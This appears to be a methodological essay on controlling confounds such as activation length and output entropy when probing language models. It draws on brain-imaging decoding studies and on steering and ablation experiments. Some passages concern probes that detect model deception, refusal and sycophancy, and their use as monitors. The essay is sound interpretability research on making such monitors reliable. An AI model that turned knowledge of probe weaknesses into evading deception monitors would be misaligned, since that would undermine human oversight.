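A control can leave part of the confound in place, remove real signal, or create false signal. Researchers can't detect these errors from real activations, because nobody knows what score an unconfounded probe should get. Neuroscientists have tested several of these controls in simulations, where they set how much of the label comes from the confound and can check whether a control gives the right answer.

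Brain-imaging results are relevant because decoding a brain scan is nearly the same procedure as probing a language model. In both, a researcher trains a classifier, usually linear, on long vectors and scores it on held-out examples. The main difference is the amount of data. A brain study may have a few hundred scans with hundreds of thousands of measurements each, while the study of training order had 12,800 training examples with 2,048 coordinates each. Some of the biases below shrink with more examples, but others do not.

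### Decoding gender while controlling for brain size

Snoek and colleagues tried to decode gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men without relying on brain size. One version of the data contained grey matter measurements at 412,473 points, and the other contained white matter measurements at 128,340 points. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

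To balance the data, they discarded people until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender. This removed 46% of the grey-matter scans and 40% of the white-matter scans. To regress out brain size, they predicted each measurement from it and kept the residual. They tried two versions of this. In one, they fitted the regression to the whole dataset before cross-validation. In the other, they fitted it within each fold to the nine training parts and applied the same coefficients to the tenth.

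The table gives F1 scores from their 2018 preprint, where they took 0.5 as chance. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Brain size as the only input | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Scans, no control | Up to about 0.85 |
| Scans, balanced | Often higher than with no control, especially for grey matter |
| Scans, regression on the whole dataset | Significantly below chance for all white-matter tests and some grey-matter tests |
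| Scans, regression inside each fold | About 0.70 |

Brain size correlates strongly with gender and also affects the scans, so a working control should lower the accuracy of predicting gender from scans without pushing it below chance. Only regressing out brain size within each cross-validation fold did this.

### Why balancing can raise the score

Suppose there are 100 early and 100 late facts. Of the late facts, 80 have long activations and 20 have short ones, and the early facts have the reverse (20 long and 80 short). A probe uses a single two-valued feature of the activation, with one value suggesting *late* and the other *early*.

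| Facts | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length for their class (late and long, early and short) | 160 | 96 (60%) |
| Unusual length for their class (late and short, early and long) | 40 | 36 (90%) |

The probe's accuracy is 132 out of 200, or 66%. None of it comes from length, because exactly half of the activations in both the long and short groups have the value that suggests *late*. Balancing keeps all 40 unusual facts and 40 of the typical ones. The expected number of correct answers is then $36 + 24 = 60$ out of 80, so accuracy rises to 75%.

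Balancing discarded only facts of typical length, which this probe classifies less accurately. Snoek and colleagues found the same pattern in their scans and in simulated data. In one simulated dataset, the score rose from 0.589 to 0.801 after balancing. The classifier had misclassified 75% of the examples that were discarded and 20% of those that were kept. They chose that dataset from 1,000 because it had the largest increase, so it illustrates the mechanism but not the usual size of the effect. In another simulation, with real signal present, the classifier scored higher with balancing than with no control only when the confound contributed little to the result.

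They call the increase a bias and conclude that researchers should not balance by discarding data. That conclusion seems too strong. In the example, 75% correctly measures how well the feature separates early from late facts of the same length when both classes are equally common, but not how well it works on ordinary data. The mistake is to infer from the lack of a drop between the two scores that length played no part.

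More data does not help, since the percentages would be the same with 200,000 facts. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not balance their test set, so easier test examples cannot have inflated the training-order results.

### Why regression on the whole dataset can fall below chance

In the extreme case where the confound is identical to the label, regressing it out subtracts each class's average from its members. If two late facts have values of 4 and 6 on some coordinate, and two early facts have values of 1 and 3, the residuals are −1 and 1 in both classes.

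If the classifier now trains on the late fact at −1 and the early fact at 1, it learns that lower values mean *late*. It then misclassifies both test facts, the late one at 1 and the early one at −1. Swapping the training and test facts gives the same result, so the accuracy is 0%.

The regression made the class averages equal over the whole dataset. If one class has the higher average in the training part, it must therefore have the lower average in the test part, so a classifier that learns the training pattern fails on the test part.

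With a weaker confound, the effect is smaller. Let $r$ be the correlation between confound and label, and $N$ the number of examples. A coordinate that contains only noise still correlates slightly with the label by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Regression on the whole dataset shrinks this to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - r^2}{N}}.$$

For $r = 0.65$ and 217 scans, the standard deviation of the correlations falls from 0.068 to 0.052. The correlations are then closer to zero than expected by chance, so those in the training and test parts tend to have opposite signs. In Snoek and colleagues' simulations of pure noise, accuracy fell further below 50% as the confound's correlation with the label and the number of features increased, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation.

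Fitting the regression inside each fold removes the problem because the test examples no longer influence the coefficients. In the four-fact example, regression on a training set of one late and one early fact leaves residuals of 0 for both, so the classifier can only guess. In the noise simulations, accuracy with this version stayed at chance for every strength of confound and every number of features.

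Other data support the fold-wise method. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More et al., 2020) decoded sex from brain activity at rest and found that the fold-wise method predicted performance on new data better than regression on the whole dataset did. Results were mixed when the confounds had a different relationship to the other variables in the new data.

Language model studies should also use the fold-wise method, although skipping it does them less harm. With 12,800 examples, the chance correlations are only about 0.009, too small to hide a strong signal. The bias also lowers scores, so it cannot explain why Kumar's deception probes still worked after he removed entropy. It matters more for a weak probe trained on a few hundred examples, where a researcher could mistake the bias for proof that the confound explained the probe's entire result.

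### Reaction time and the direction of a confound

A well-known dispute in brain imaging may involve this bias. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) decoded which of two rules a person was following. According to Discover's *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems*, the two rules were equally difficult on average, but individuals could find one harder than the other. When Todd and colleagues controlled for each person's reaction times, decoding fell to chance in many parts of the brain.

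Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) explain in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* why equal average reaction times offered no protection. Suppose one person takes 0.8 seconds with rule A and 1.0 with rule B, and another takes 1.0 and 0.8. The average difference between the rules is zero because the two people's differences cancel. But a classifier trained separately on each person can use reaction time to tell the rules apart in both cases, so its accuracy is high for each person and remains high when averaged.

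The same can happen when researchers train a separate probe for each model. In Kumar's factual questions, lying raised average entropy in the 4B model and lowered it in the 27B model. Averaging over models would hide both differences, so a researcher has to check the confound in each model and at each token position where they train a probe.

Todd and colleagues regressed out reaction time on the whole dataset, and decoding disappeared. Snoek and colleagues suggest that bias from this regression could explain why. Woolgar and colleagues controlled for reaction time earlier in the analysis, while estimating the activity pattern for each event, and could still decode the rule in many areas.

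### Running the same analysis on the confound

Balancing an experiment in advance can also produce scores below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four scanning runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. The brain signal depends only on trial order and is 10 for the first trial and 20 for the second.

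| Run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a *t*-test, the standard comparison of two averages, shows no difference. But suppose a researcher trains a classifier on runs 2, 3 and 4 and tests it on run 1. In the training runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that higher values mean A and gets both trials in run 1 wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%. As with regression on the whole dataset, because the conditions are equal over all the data, any difference between them in the training runs must be reversed in the test run.

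An ordinary check on the confound would miss this. If reaction times follow the same pattern, a *t*-test on them also shows no difference, and the researcher wrongly concludes that trial order is harmless. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running exactly the same analysis on the confound as on the main data. Here, cross-validated classification of the reaction times would also give 0% accuracy, which would reveal the problem.

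They suggest doing this with variables from the experimental design, extra measurements such as reaction time or age, and simulated data that contain no effect. They also recommend positive controls, which check that the analysis can detect an effect known to be present.

For a language model, the simplest version trains a classifier on the norm or entropy alone, using the same training and test splits as the main probe. But as shown earlier, a classifier given only the norm can differ from a probe that has to extract length from thousands of coordinates. A closer simulation would keep each activation's length and give it the direction of another activation chosen at random from either class. The activations would keep any direction they share, but direction would no longer predict the label. If the same probe still scored above chance on held-out examples, it could only be using length.

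To make a positive control, the researcher adds a small fixed vector to half of the activations, chosen at random within groups of similar length, and labels each activation by whether it received the vector. If a probe detects the vector before balancing or regression but not afterwards, the balancing or regression is removing real signal.

In the second worked example by Görgen and colleagues, a linear classifier decodes a difference in variance between two classes, which can happen even when the class means are equal, as an earlier section explained. A *t*-test on the confound would miss this difference, but running the same classifier on simulated data with equal means and unequal variances would detect it.

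### Adjusting the predictions instead of the inputs

As the earlier entropy example showed, using linear regression to remove a confound from the inputs can leave a curved relationship for the classifier to use. More flexible regressions remove more, but Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* that a very flexible regression overfits. It explains some of the variation in the inputs by chance and so removes signal unrelated to the confound.

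Researchers can instead leave the inputs alone, train the classifier as usual, and control for the confound in its predictions on held-out examples. They measure how well the confound predicts the label, how well the classifier's predictions do, and how well the two do together. For example, the confound might explain 30% of the variance in the label, the predictions 35%, and both together 42%.

| Share of variance in the label | |
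|---|---|
| Only the predictions explain it | 42 − 30 = 12% |
| Only the confound explains it | 42 − 35 = 7% |
| Either could explain it | 30 + 35 − 42 = 23% |

The 12% is what the classifier contributes beyond the confound. Because each example has only one prediction, the researcher can plot it against the confound and fit a curve, which is much harder for thousands of coordinates at once. Carmichael's partial correlations between probe score and loss also use a single score per example.

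Snoek and colleagues reject a similar-sounding method, in which the researcher adds the confound to the classifier's inputs and reports the classifier's total performance. They are right, because high performance could come entirely from the confound. Their objection does not apply to measuring how much the classifier improves on one given only the confound.

Adjusting predictions tests only the probe the researcher trained. If length is the easiest cue, that probe may rely on it and miss a weaker signal elsewhere in the activation. Its predictions would then add no information beyond length, although a probe trained on residuals might detect the weaker signal.

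### Balancing only the test set

Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend a third approach, the balanced test set described in the section on matching. To build it, they start with all the participants and repeatedly remove four at random, favouring those whose combination of label and confound is more common than it would be if the two were independent. They train the classifier on the participants left out of the test set.

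They caution that a strong confound leaves few test examples to choose from, so every repetition may select nearly the same people. That would make cross-validation pointless, so they recommend checking how much the test sets overlap. For a categorical confound, such as which hospital scanned the patient, they suggest putting different categories in the training and test sets. Kumar's test on unfamiliar writing styles followed the same idea.

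This design also makes the confound stronger in the training data. In the example of 200 facts, a test set with 20 facts from each combination of class and length would use up all the late, short facts and all the early, long ones. Length would then perfectly predict class in the remaining 120. It is impressive if a probe passes the test after such training, but a failure may only mean that the probe learned to use length because the split made it so predictive. Language model researchers can often avoid this problem because they have thousands of examples and can reserve a few hundred for testing with little effect on the rest.

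### Where the recommendations conflict

In the 2019 published version of their study, Snoek and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they tested, only regressing out the confound within each cross-validation fold appears to control for it properly. Chyzhyk and colleagues accept that regression can test whether a confound fully drives a classifier, but they think accuracy after regression is probably biased. They prefer a balanced test set, which Snoek and colleagues would expect to inflate accuracy.

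Part of the disagreement comes from the simulations. Snoek and colleagues built each simulated feature as a weighted sum of the label, the confound and normally distributed noise. Linear regression is ideal for such data, but it may not work as well when the confound has a curved effect.

The rest comes from asking different questions. We can apply all the methods to the 200 facts, first to the feature unrelated to length and then to a probe that uses only length.

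| Method | Feature unrelated to length | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 66% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
| Regression inside each fold | 66% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
| Adjusting the predictions | Raises explained variance from 36% to 46% | Leaves it at 36% |
| Balanced test set | 75% accuracy | 50% accuracy |

Every method correctly rejects the length-only probe and accepts the other feature, but the methods give different estimates of how good that feature is. Weighting the balanced test set back to the natural proportions would restore the feature's 66%, but it would also restore the length-only probe's 80%. A score from a balanced test set can therefore be compared with chance, or with another probe's score on the same test set, but not with a score on ordinary data.

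Adjusting predictions and balancing the test set both suit a researcher who plans to use an existing probe as a monitor. Regressing the confound out of the inputs and then retraining the probe tests whether the activations contain any other signal.

### When regression leaks the confound

Regression can even add information about the confound to the inputs. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed this by using the label itself as the confound, so a successful control should have left nothing to predict. They trained a small decision tree, which classifies by a series of thresholds, to predict whether bank customers would open a savings product. Its AUROC was 0.75 before regression and 0.98 after. When they first shuffled every input so that none could predict the label, the AUROC still rose from 0.52 to 0.98.

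For example, a feature might be 1 for 60% of late facts and 50% of early ones, and 0 for the rest. If the label is the confound, regression subtracts 0.6 from the feature's value for every late fact and 0.5 from its value for every early one.

| | Feature was 0 | Feature was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Late | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Early | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the four values now belongs to one class, so a tree with three thresholds can classify every fact correctly. The original feature would have given 55% accuracy.

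Continuous features can also leak if their distributions are skewed. Regression let a collection of decision trees explain 23% of the variance in the label using up to 100 random skewed features unrelated to the label. The trees could explain none of the variance when the features were normally distributed.

Hamdan and colleagues repeated the test on ten public datasets. Regression on the label improved decision trees on eight of them, small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with curved boundaries on five. Confounds that correlated only partly with the label (0.2 to 0.8) also seemed to leak in five of the ten.

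Linear probes are partly protected from leakage. In the table above, both classes average zero, so by the equal-means theorem a linear probe trained on that feature can do no better than a constant prediction. Neural network probes lack this protection, so researchers should be cautious about training them on residuals. Fitting the regression inside each fold does not prevent leakage, because the confound can be recovered from the residuals in nearly the same way in the training and test parts.

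An unexpected improvement in prediction after confound regression is a warning sign. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, which the researchers attribute to leakage. Their data had strong confounds and many features.

An improvement after removing a confound can come from leakage or from uncovering a signal that the confound was masking. Shuffling the inputs before regression helps distinguish the two, since shuffled inputs contain no signal to uncover. But Hamdan and colleagues also simulated a case where leakage raised the explained variance from 29% to 42% and the shuffle test did not detect it, so passing the test does not rule out leakage.

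### Confounds measured imprecisely

All the controls above assume that the researcher has measured the right variable. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that when a confound is measured imperfectly, a variable that contributes nothing new can appear to predict an outcome even after controlling for the confound. In some of their simulations, this false result occurred nearly 100% of the time. It was most common in large samples with moderately reliable measures.

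An earlier example showed this for a probe that detects only confidence, and a general formula shows how the error depends on the quality of the measure. The reliability $\rho$ of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the thing it is supposed to measure. Let true confidence have a correlation of $a$ with the loss and $b$ with the probe's score, and suppose that the probe and the measure are related to the loss only through true confidence. After controlling for the measure, the correlation between probe and loss is

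$$\frac{ab\,(1 - \rho)}{\sqrt{(1 - a^2\rho)(1 - b^2\rho)}}.$$

This is zero only if $\rho = 1$ or the probe was irrelevant from the start. With $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.8$ and a reliability of 0.8, it is about 0.07. With 100 examples, it would be statistically significant about 11% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With 10,000 examples, it would be significant almost every time, because more data reduce the noise but leave the 0.07 unchanged.

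When the probe and the control are equally noisy, the correlation between the probe and the loss that remains after the control is largest at moderate reliability. If both were perfect, no correlation would remain, and if both were nearly all noise, neither would correlate with the loss in the first place.

Large samples therefore make this problem worse, even though they protect language model researchers from the bias of whole-dataset regression. A tiny *p*-value is no evidence that a probe detects more than confidence. The size of the remaining correlation matters more, as does how much it falls when the researcher adds a better measure. Carmichael's correlation fell when he added entropy to his controls.

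The norm does not have this problem, because a researcher can compute it exactly from the activation. Output entropy is also exact if the researcher claims only that a probe does not depend on the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. It is only an approximation if the claim is that the probe does not detect confidence, because entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. Its reliability as a measure of confidence is unknown.

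Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat several imperfect measures as signs of one hidden variable and estimate how noisy each measure is. A probing study could use such a model to combine entropy, the probability of the correct answer and agreement among sampled answers. The simplest versions assume that the measures' errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the measures come from the same output distribution.

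## Interventions: is confidence a rival explanation or a consequence?

Balancing and regression both remove confidence as a confound, which is right only if confidence differs between the classes for a reason unrelated to the property. Researchers cannot tell from correlations whether it does, so some change the activations directly and measure the effect on the output.

### Three reasons for a difference in confidence

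Suppose a researcher accidentally puts the easier facts in the late group. Difficulty then determines both a fact's group and the model's confidence, so confidence separates the groups even if training order has no effect on the activations. Comparing only facts with equal confidence removes this false signal.

Suppose instead that both groups are equally difficult, but the model is more confident about late facts because it learned them more recently. Confidence is then a *mediator*, a step through which training order affects the activations. Comparing only facts with equal confidence removes a real effect of training order, a mistake epidemiologists call *over-adjustment*.

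Training order and difficulty could also be unrelated to each other but both affect confidence, which would make confidence a *collider*. Controlling for a collider creates an association between its causes. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of ear and throat infections that occur independently. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, those without an ear infection are more likely than the others to have a throat infection, because they came for some other reason.

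For example, suppose there are 100 facts of each kind below, and being late and being easy each add one point to the model's confidence.

| Confidence | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | 1 | 2 |

Balancing on confidence discards the hard early facts and the easy late ones, because no fact from the other class matches their confidence. This leaves only easy early facts and hard late ones. A probe that detects only difficulty would have scored 50% before balancing, but it can now classify every remaining fact correctly.

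On an ordinary test set, this probe would fall to 50%. The unbalanced test set in the training-order study therefore protects against such falsely high scores. But a probe trained on the balanced data may learn to use difficulty, which does not help on the test set, so some of the drop after balancing could come from the balancing itself.

The false association is weaker when confidence has many other causes. If being late and being easy each have a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and none with each other, their partial correlation after controlling for confidence is $-0.25 / 0.75 \approx -0.33$. With correlations of 0.2, it is only about −0.04.

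### Why correlations cannot decide

Suppose a fact's appearing late in training correlates with one coordinate of the activation, but the partial correlation is zero after controlling for confidence. This could happen because the researcher put easy facts in the late group. Zero is then the right answer, because training order did not affect the coordinate. It could also happen because late training made the model more confident, in which case zero is misleading, since training order did change the coordinate.

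*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that over-adjustment can strengthen or reverse a result, although researchers often expect it only to weaken one. In the paper's simulation, education lowers breast cancer risk by reducing smoking, but raises it by more through other routes. Women with more education have a risk 2 percentage points higher overall, and controlling for smoking raises this estimate to 13 points.

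The same can happen with a probe. If late training raises a coordinate by 3 directly but lowers it by 2 through confidence, the classes differ by 1. Holding confidence fixed increases the difference to 3. A probe can therefore score higher after we control for confidence, even without the leakage described in the previous section.

Confidence can also be a mediator and a collider at once. If difficulty affects both confidence and the activations, controlling for confidence alone removes a real effect of training order and adds a false one. Smit and colleagues warn that the combined error can go in any direction. Also controlling for difficulty would prevent the false association, but the researcher would have to measure difficulty.

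### Training order as a cause of confidence

In the training-order study, a shared cause such as difficulty is unlikely, because probes failed when the model trained on all the groups together. The training order therefore probably caused any difference in confidence after sequential training.

In this study, balancing on confidence therefore tests the narrower claim that the activations encode training order other than through confidence. A drop in accuracy would support the possibility, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise, that the direction reflects confidence, but it would not make the original result an artefact.

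Independent evidence indicates that training order affects a model's probabilities. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. The test correlates the order of the first model's training examples with the probabilities the second model assigns to them. It works even after the second model is fine-tuned.

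The forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* describes a linear map fitted from a model's activations to the logit it had given the correct token. In the second half of the model, except for the last layer, the map explained more than 60% of the variance in that logit. If the model has a lower loss on recent data, the recency probe might be reading the same information.

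One of the training-order experiments fits this idea. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model in two stages, using every alias in both but with different questions. Probes identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy. If the main probe detects how familiar an alias is, it should do badly here, because every alias appeared in both stages. But the same result would follow if the model tracks how recently it was trained on each person rather than on each question.

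### Surprise as a cause of output entropy

At any one token, a model computes its middle-layer activation before its output, so output entropy cannot cause that activation. The two can still share an earlier cause. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied one possible shared cause, the model's surprise at the token it has just read. Surprise ($S$) is the model's loss on that token.

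They first changed only the incoming token. For each of 20 chat prompts and 50 web passages, they appended tokens from 20 different ranks in the model's predicted distribution and measured the entropy of its next prediction. They used Llama-3.1-70B, with the base version as a comparison on the web passages. If $H$ is the entropy before the new token and $\Delta H$ is the change after it, the results approximately followed

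$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own predictions is $H$, so $S - H$ measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope $a$ was similar in all three conditions. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

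To test whether the activations carry this effect, they then sorted activations into bins by surprise, averaged each bin, and steered the model towards each average. Steering towards low surprise lowered output entropy, and steering towards high surprise raised it. They repeated the procedure with activations binned by output entropy.

| | Steering by surprise | Steering by entropy |
|---|---|---|
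| Layers changed, out of 80 | 0–39 | 4–20 |
| Size of change, as a multiple of the bin's distance from the mean | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Effect on output entropy | About as large as the range of the bins | 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text, for bins spanning 0.93 nats |

The activations clearly contained information about output entropy, but changing that information barely affected the output. So even if a probe can read confidence from a direction, that direction may do little to produce the confidence.

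The comparison between surprise and entropy is weaker than it looks, because the surprise experiment changed more than twice as many layers as the entropy experiment. Asvin G. and Lindsey also report no comparison with random changes of the same length, which would show how much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. However, the size of the changes alone does not easily explain why low-surprise directions lowered entropy while high-surprise directions raised it.

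If recent aliases are less surprising to a model, that could reduce its output entropy. The lower entropy would then be a consequence of recency, and controlling for entropy would remove real signal. This is plausible, but the surprise study did not test training order. A researcher could check it by measuring the model's surprise at each token of the alias, which can differ between two aliases even when the entropy before each token is the same.

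In other datasets, entropy is a confound. Five instruction-tuned models each had lower entropy on their own answers than on the other four models' answers to the same questions. If the model wrote the honest answers in a deception dataset and someone else wrote the deceptive ones, authorship would produce a difference in entropy unrelated to deception, and controlling for entropy would help. Having the model write both kinds of answer would be better because it would also remove any other effects of authorship.

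The right control also depends on the kind of text. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's study, the directions that tracked surprise and entropy in a model's own chat answers were nearly at right angles to the directions that tracked them in another model's answers. Removing an entropy direction found in one kind of text may therefore leave most of the entropy information intact in another kind.

### Random changes of the same length

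Almost any large change to an activation disrupts a model. To check whether a steering vector's direction matters, a researcher can compare the vector with random vectors scaled to the same length. If many of these *norm-matched* vectors change the output as much as the steering vector does, size alone can explain the effect.

A random vector with the same length as a steering vector can still produce an activation of a different length. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation. Adding one of length 5 to an activation of length 20 gives a length of $\sqrt{400 + 25} \approx 20.6$. A steering vector of length 5 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the activation gives $\sqrt{400 + 25 + 100} \approx 22.9$. This difference can matter, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that making steered activations longer reduced the damage to the model's predictions.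 Rescaling both resulting activations to the same length would remove the difference.

Random vectors can also be too weak a control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly lies along directions in which they vary little. A stricter control builds the steering vectors from real activations. In the surprise experiment, for instance, the researcher could shuffle the surprise values before sorting the activations into bins, then rescale each new steering vector to the length of the original.

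### Changing direction and length by equal amounts

The same kind of matching allows a comparison between an activation's length and its direction. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, move each activation a chosen distance $\delta$ in one of two ways. They either multiply it by $1 \pm \delta / \lVert h \rVert$, which changes only its length, or rotate it towards a random direction by the angle

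$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2 \lVert h \rVert^2}\right).$$

If an intervention moves an activation of length 20 by a distance of 5, scaling changes its length to 15 or 25, while rotation turns it by about 14 degrees and keeps its length at 20.

They applied these changes to every token at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, then measured the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and its accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences that test subject–verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The unchanged model had a loss of 4.11 and an accuracy of 89.5%.

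| Distance | Added loss: scaling | Added loss: rotation | Agreement accuracy: scaling | Agreement accuracy: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotation increased the loss more than scaling did, adding about 43 times as much at a distance of 1, but scaling did more damage to agreement. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation* and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms.

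We would expect the loss result, because each layer normalises its input, which largely cancels a change in length but not a rotation. The agreement result is harder to explain. Vardhan and Teja found that words deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure had longer activations, but the correlation was only 0.14. They also chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten activations. If the two sentences in a pair sometimes received opposite changes, this would disrupt the comparison between them for reasons unrelated to grammar.

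The two changes also did not stay equal in size. Both moved the activations a distance of 5 at each changed layer, but by the final layer the rotated activations were 124 units from their original values, compared with 39 for the scaled ones. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that changes of equal distance may not be equally disruptive, because a model responds more strongly to some directions than others.

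They restrict their conclusions to models with LayerNorm, and results vary even among those. Restoring the original attention outputs recovered 28% of the damage from rotation and 15% of the damage from scaling in Pythia-410M, compared with 27% and 34% in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, scaling by a small amount increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did. Normalisation may not explain this difference, since RMSNorm also cancels changes in length and TinyLlama was the only RMSNorm model they tested.

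The study also shows that length can affect a model's output even when a probe can learn little from it. A probe for parts of speech reached 81.6% accuracy using direction alone and 29.7% using length alone, with chance at 16.7%. Yet changing length damaged agreement more than changing direction did. A poor result from a length-only probe is therefore good evidence that length does not explain another probe's success, but it does not show that the model does not use length.

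### Removing a direction

Steering shows that a direction *can* change a behaviour, but the behaviour may not normally depend on it. To test for dependence, a researcher can remove the direction from the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

A 2026 forum post proposes this as a standard check on safety probes. Its author tested refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 22 cases across four model families. Steering along a direction changed the behaviour as expected, but removing that direction did not always do so. In Gemma 2, removing the difference between class means from the activations raised refusals by 3 percentage points, when it should have lowered them.

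The author's explanation is that the difference between class means can combine the property with a confound, such as formality. Suppose the harmful prompts used to find the direction were also more formal than the harmless ones, so that the class means differ by 1 on a coordinate that drives refusal and by 3 on one that tracks formality. The direction is $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$. Removing it turns a formal harmful prompt at $(1, 3)$ into $(0, 0)$, but an informal one at $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.9, -0.3)$, so the model would probably still refuse it.

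To reduce this problem, the author removed the largest source of variation within the classes and recomputed the difference between class means. In Gemma 2, removing this new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. The full procedure uses the new direction if its cosine similarity to the old one is below 0.80, then tests whether removing the chosen direction changes the behaviour. It found a direction that passed in 17 of the 22 cases and correctly reported failure in the other 5.

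This is preliminary evidence, because the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 cases. A failed removal test is also ambiguous, since later layers may rebuild the removed information, or the model may represent the property along several directions.

### When the model itself uses the confound

A direction can pass both the steering and removal tests and still represent the confound. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned their two-stage model to report the stage in which it had learned an alias, and it was right for 79.8% of aliases left out of this extra training. The model might have learned to answer *late* whenever it was confident. Steering along a confidence direction would then change its answers, and removing that direction would make them less accurate. The tests would show that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents training order.

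Another experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey suggests a way to separate the two. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Replacing the information it had stored about the user's question with information from a related question changed its verdict. They split the effect into a component along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. The surprise and entropy component alone did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect.

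A researcher could use the same method on the model that reports training stages. They would replace only the confidence component of an early alias's activation with that of a late alias, then repeat the test, replacing only the remainder. If the confidence component is enough to change the answer to *late*, the model can use confidence to answer questions about training order. If only the remainder changes the answer, the answer depends on something other than the measured confidence directions, which could be training order or a confound the researcher has not considered.
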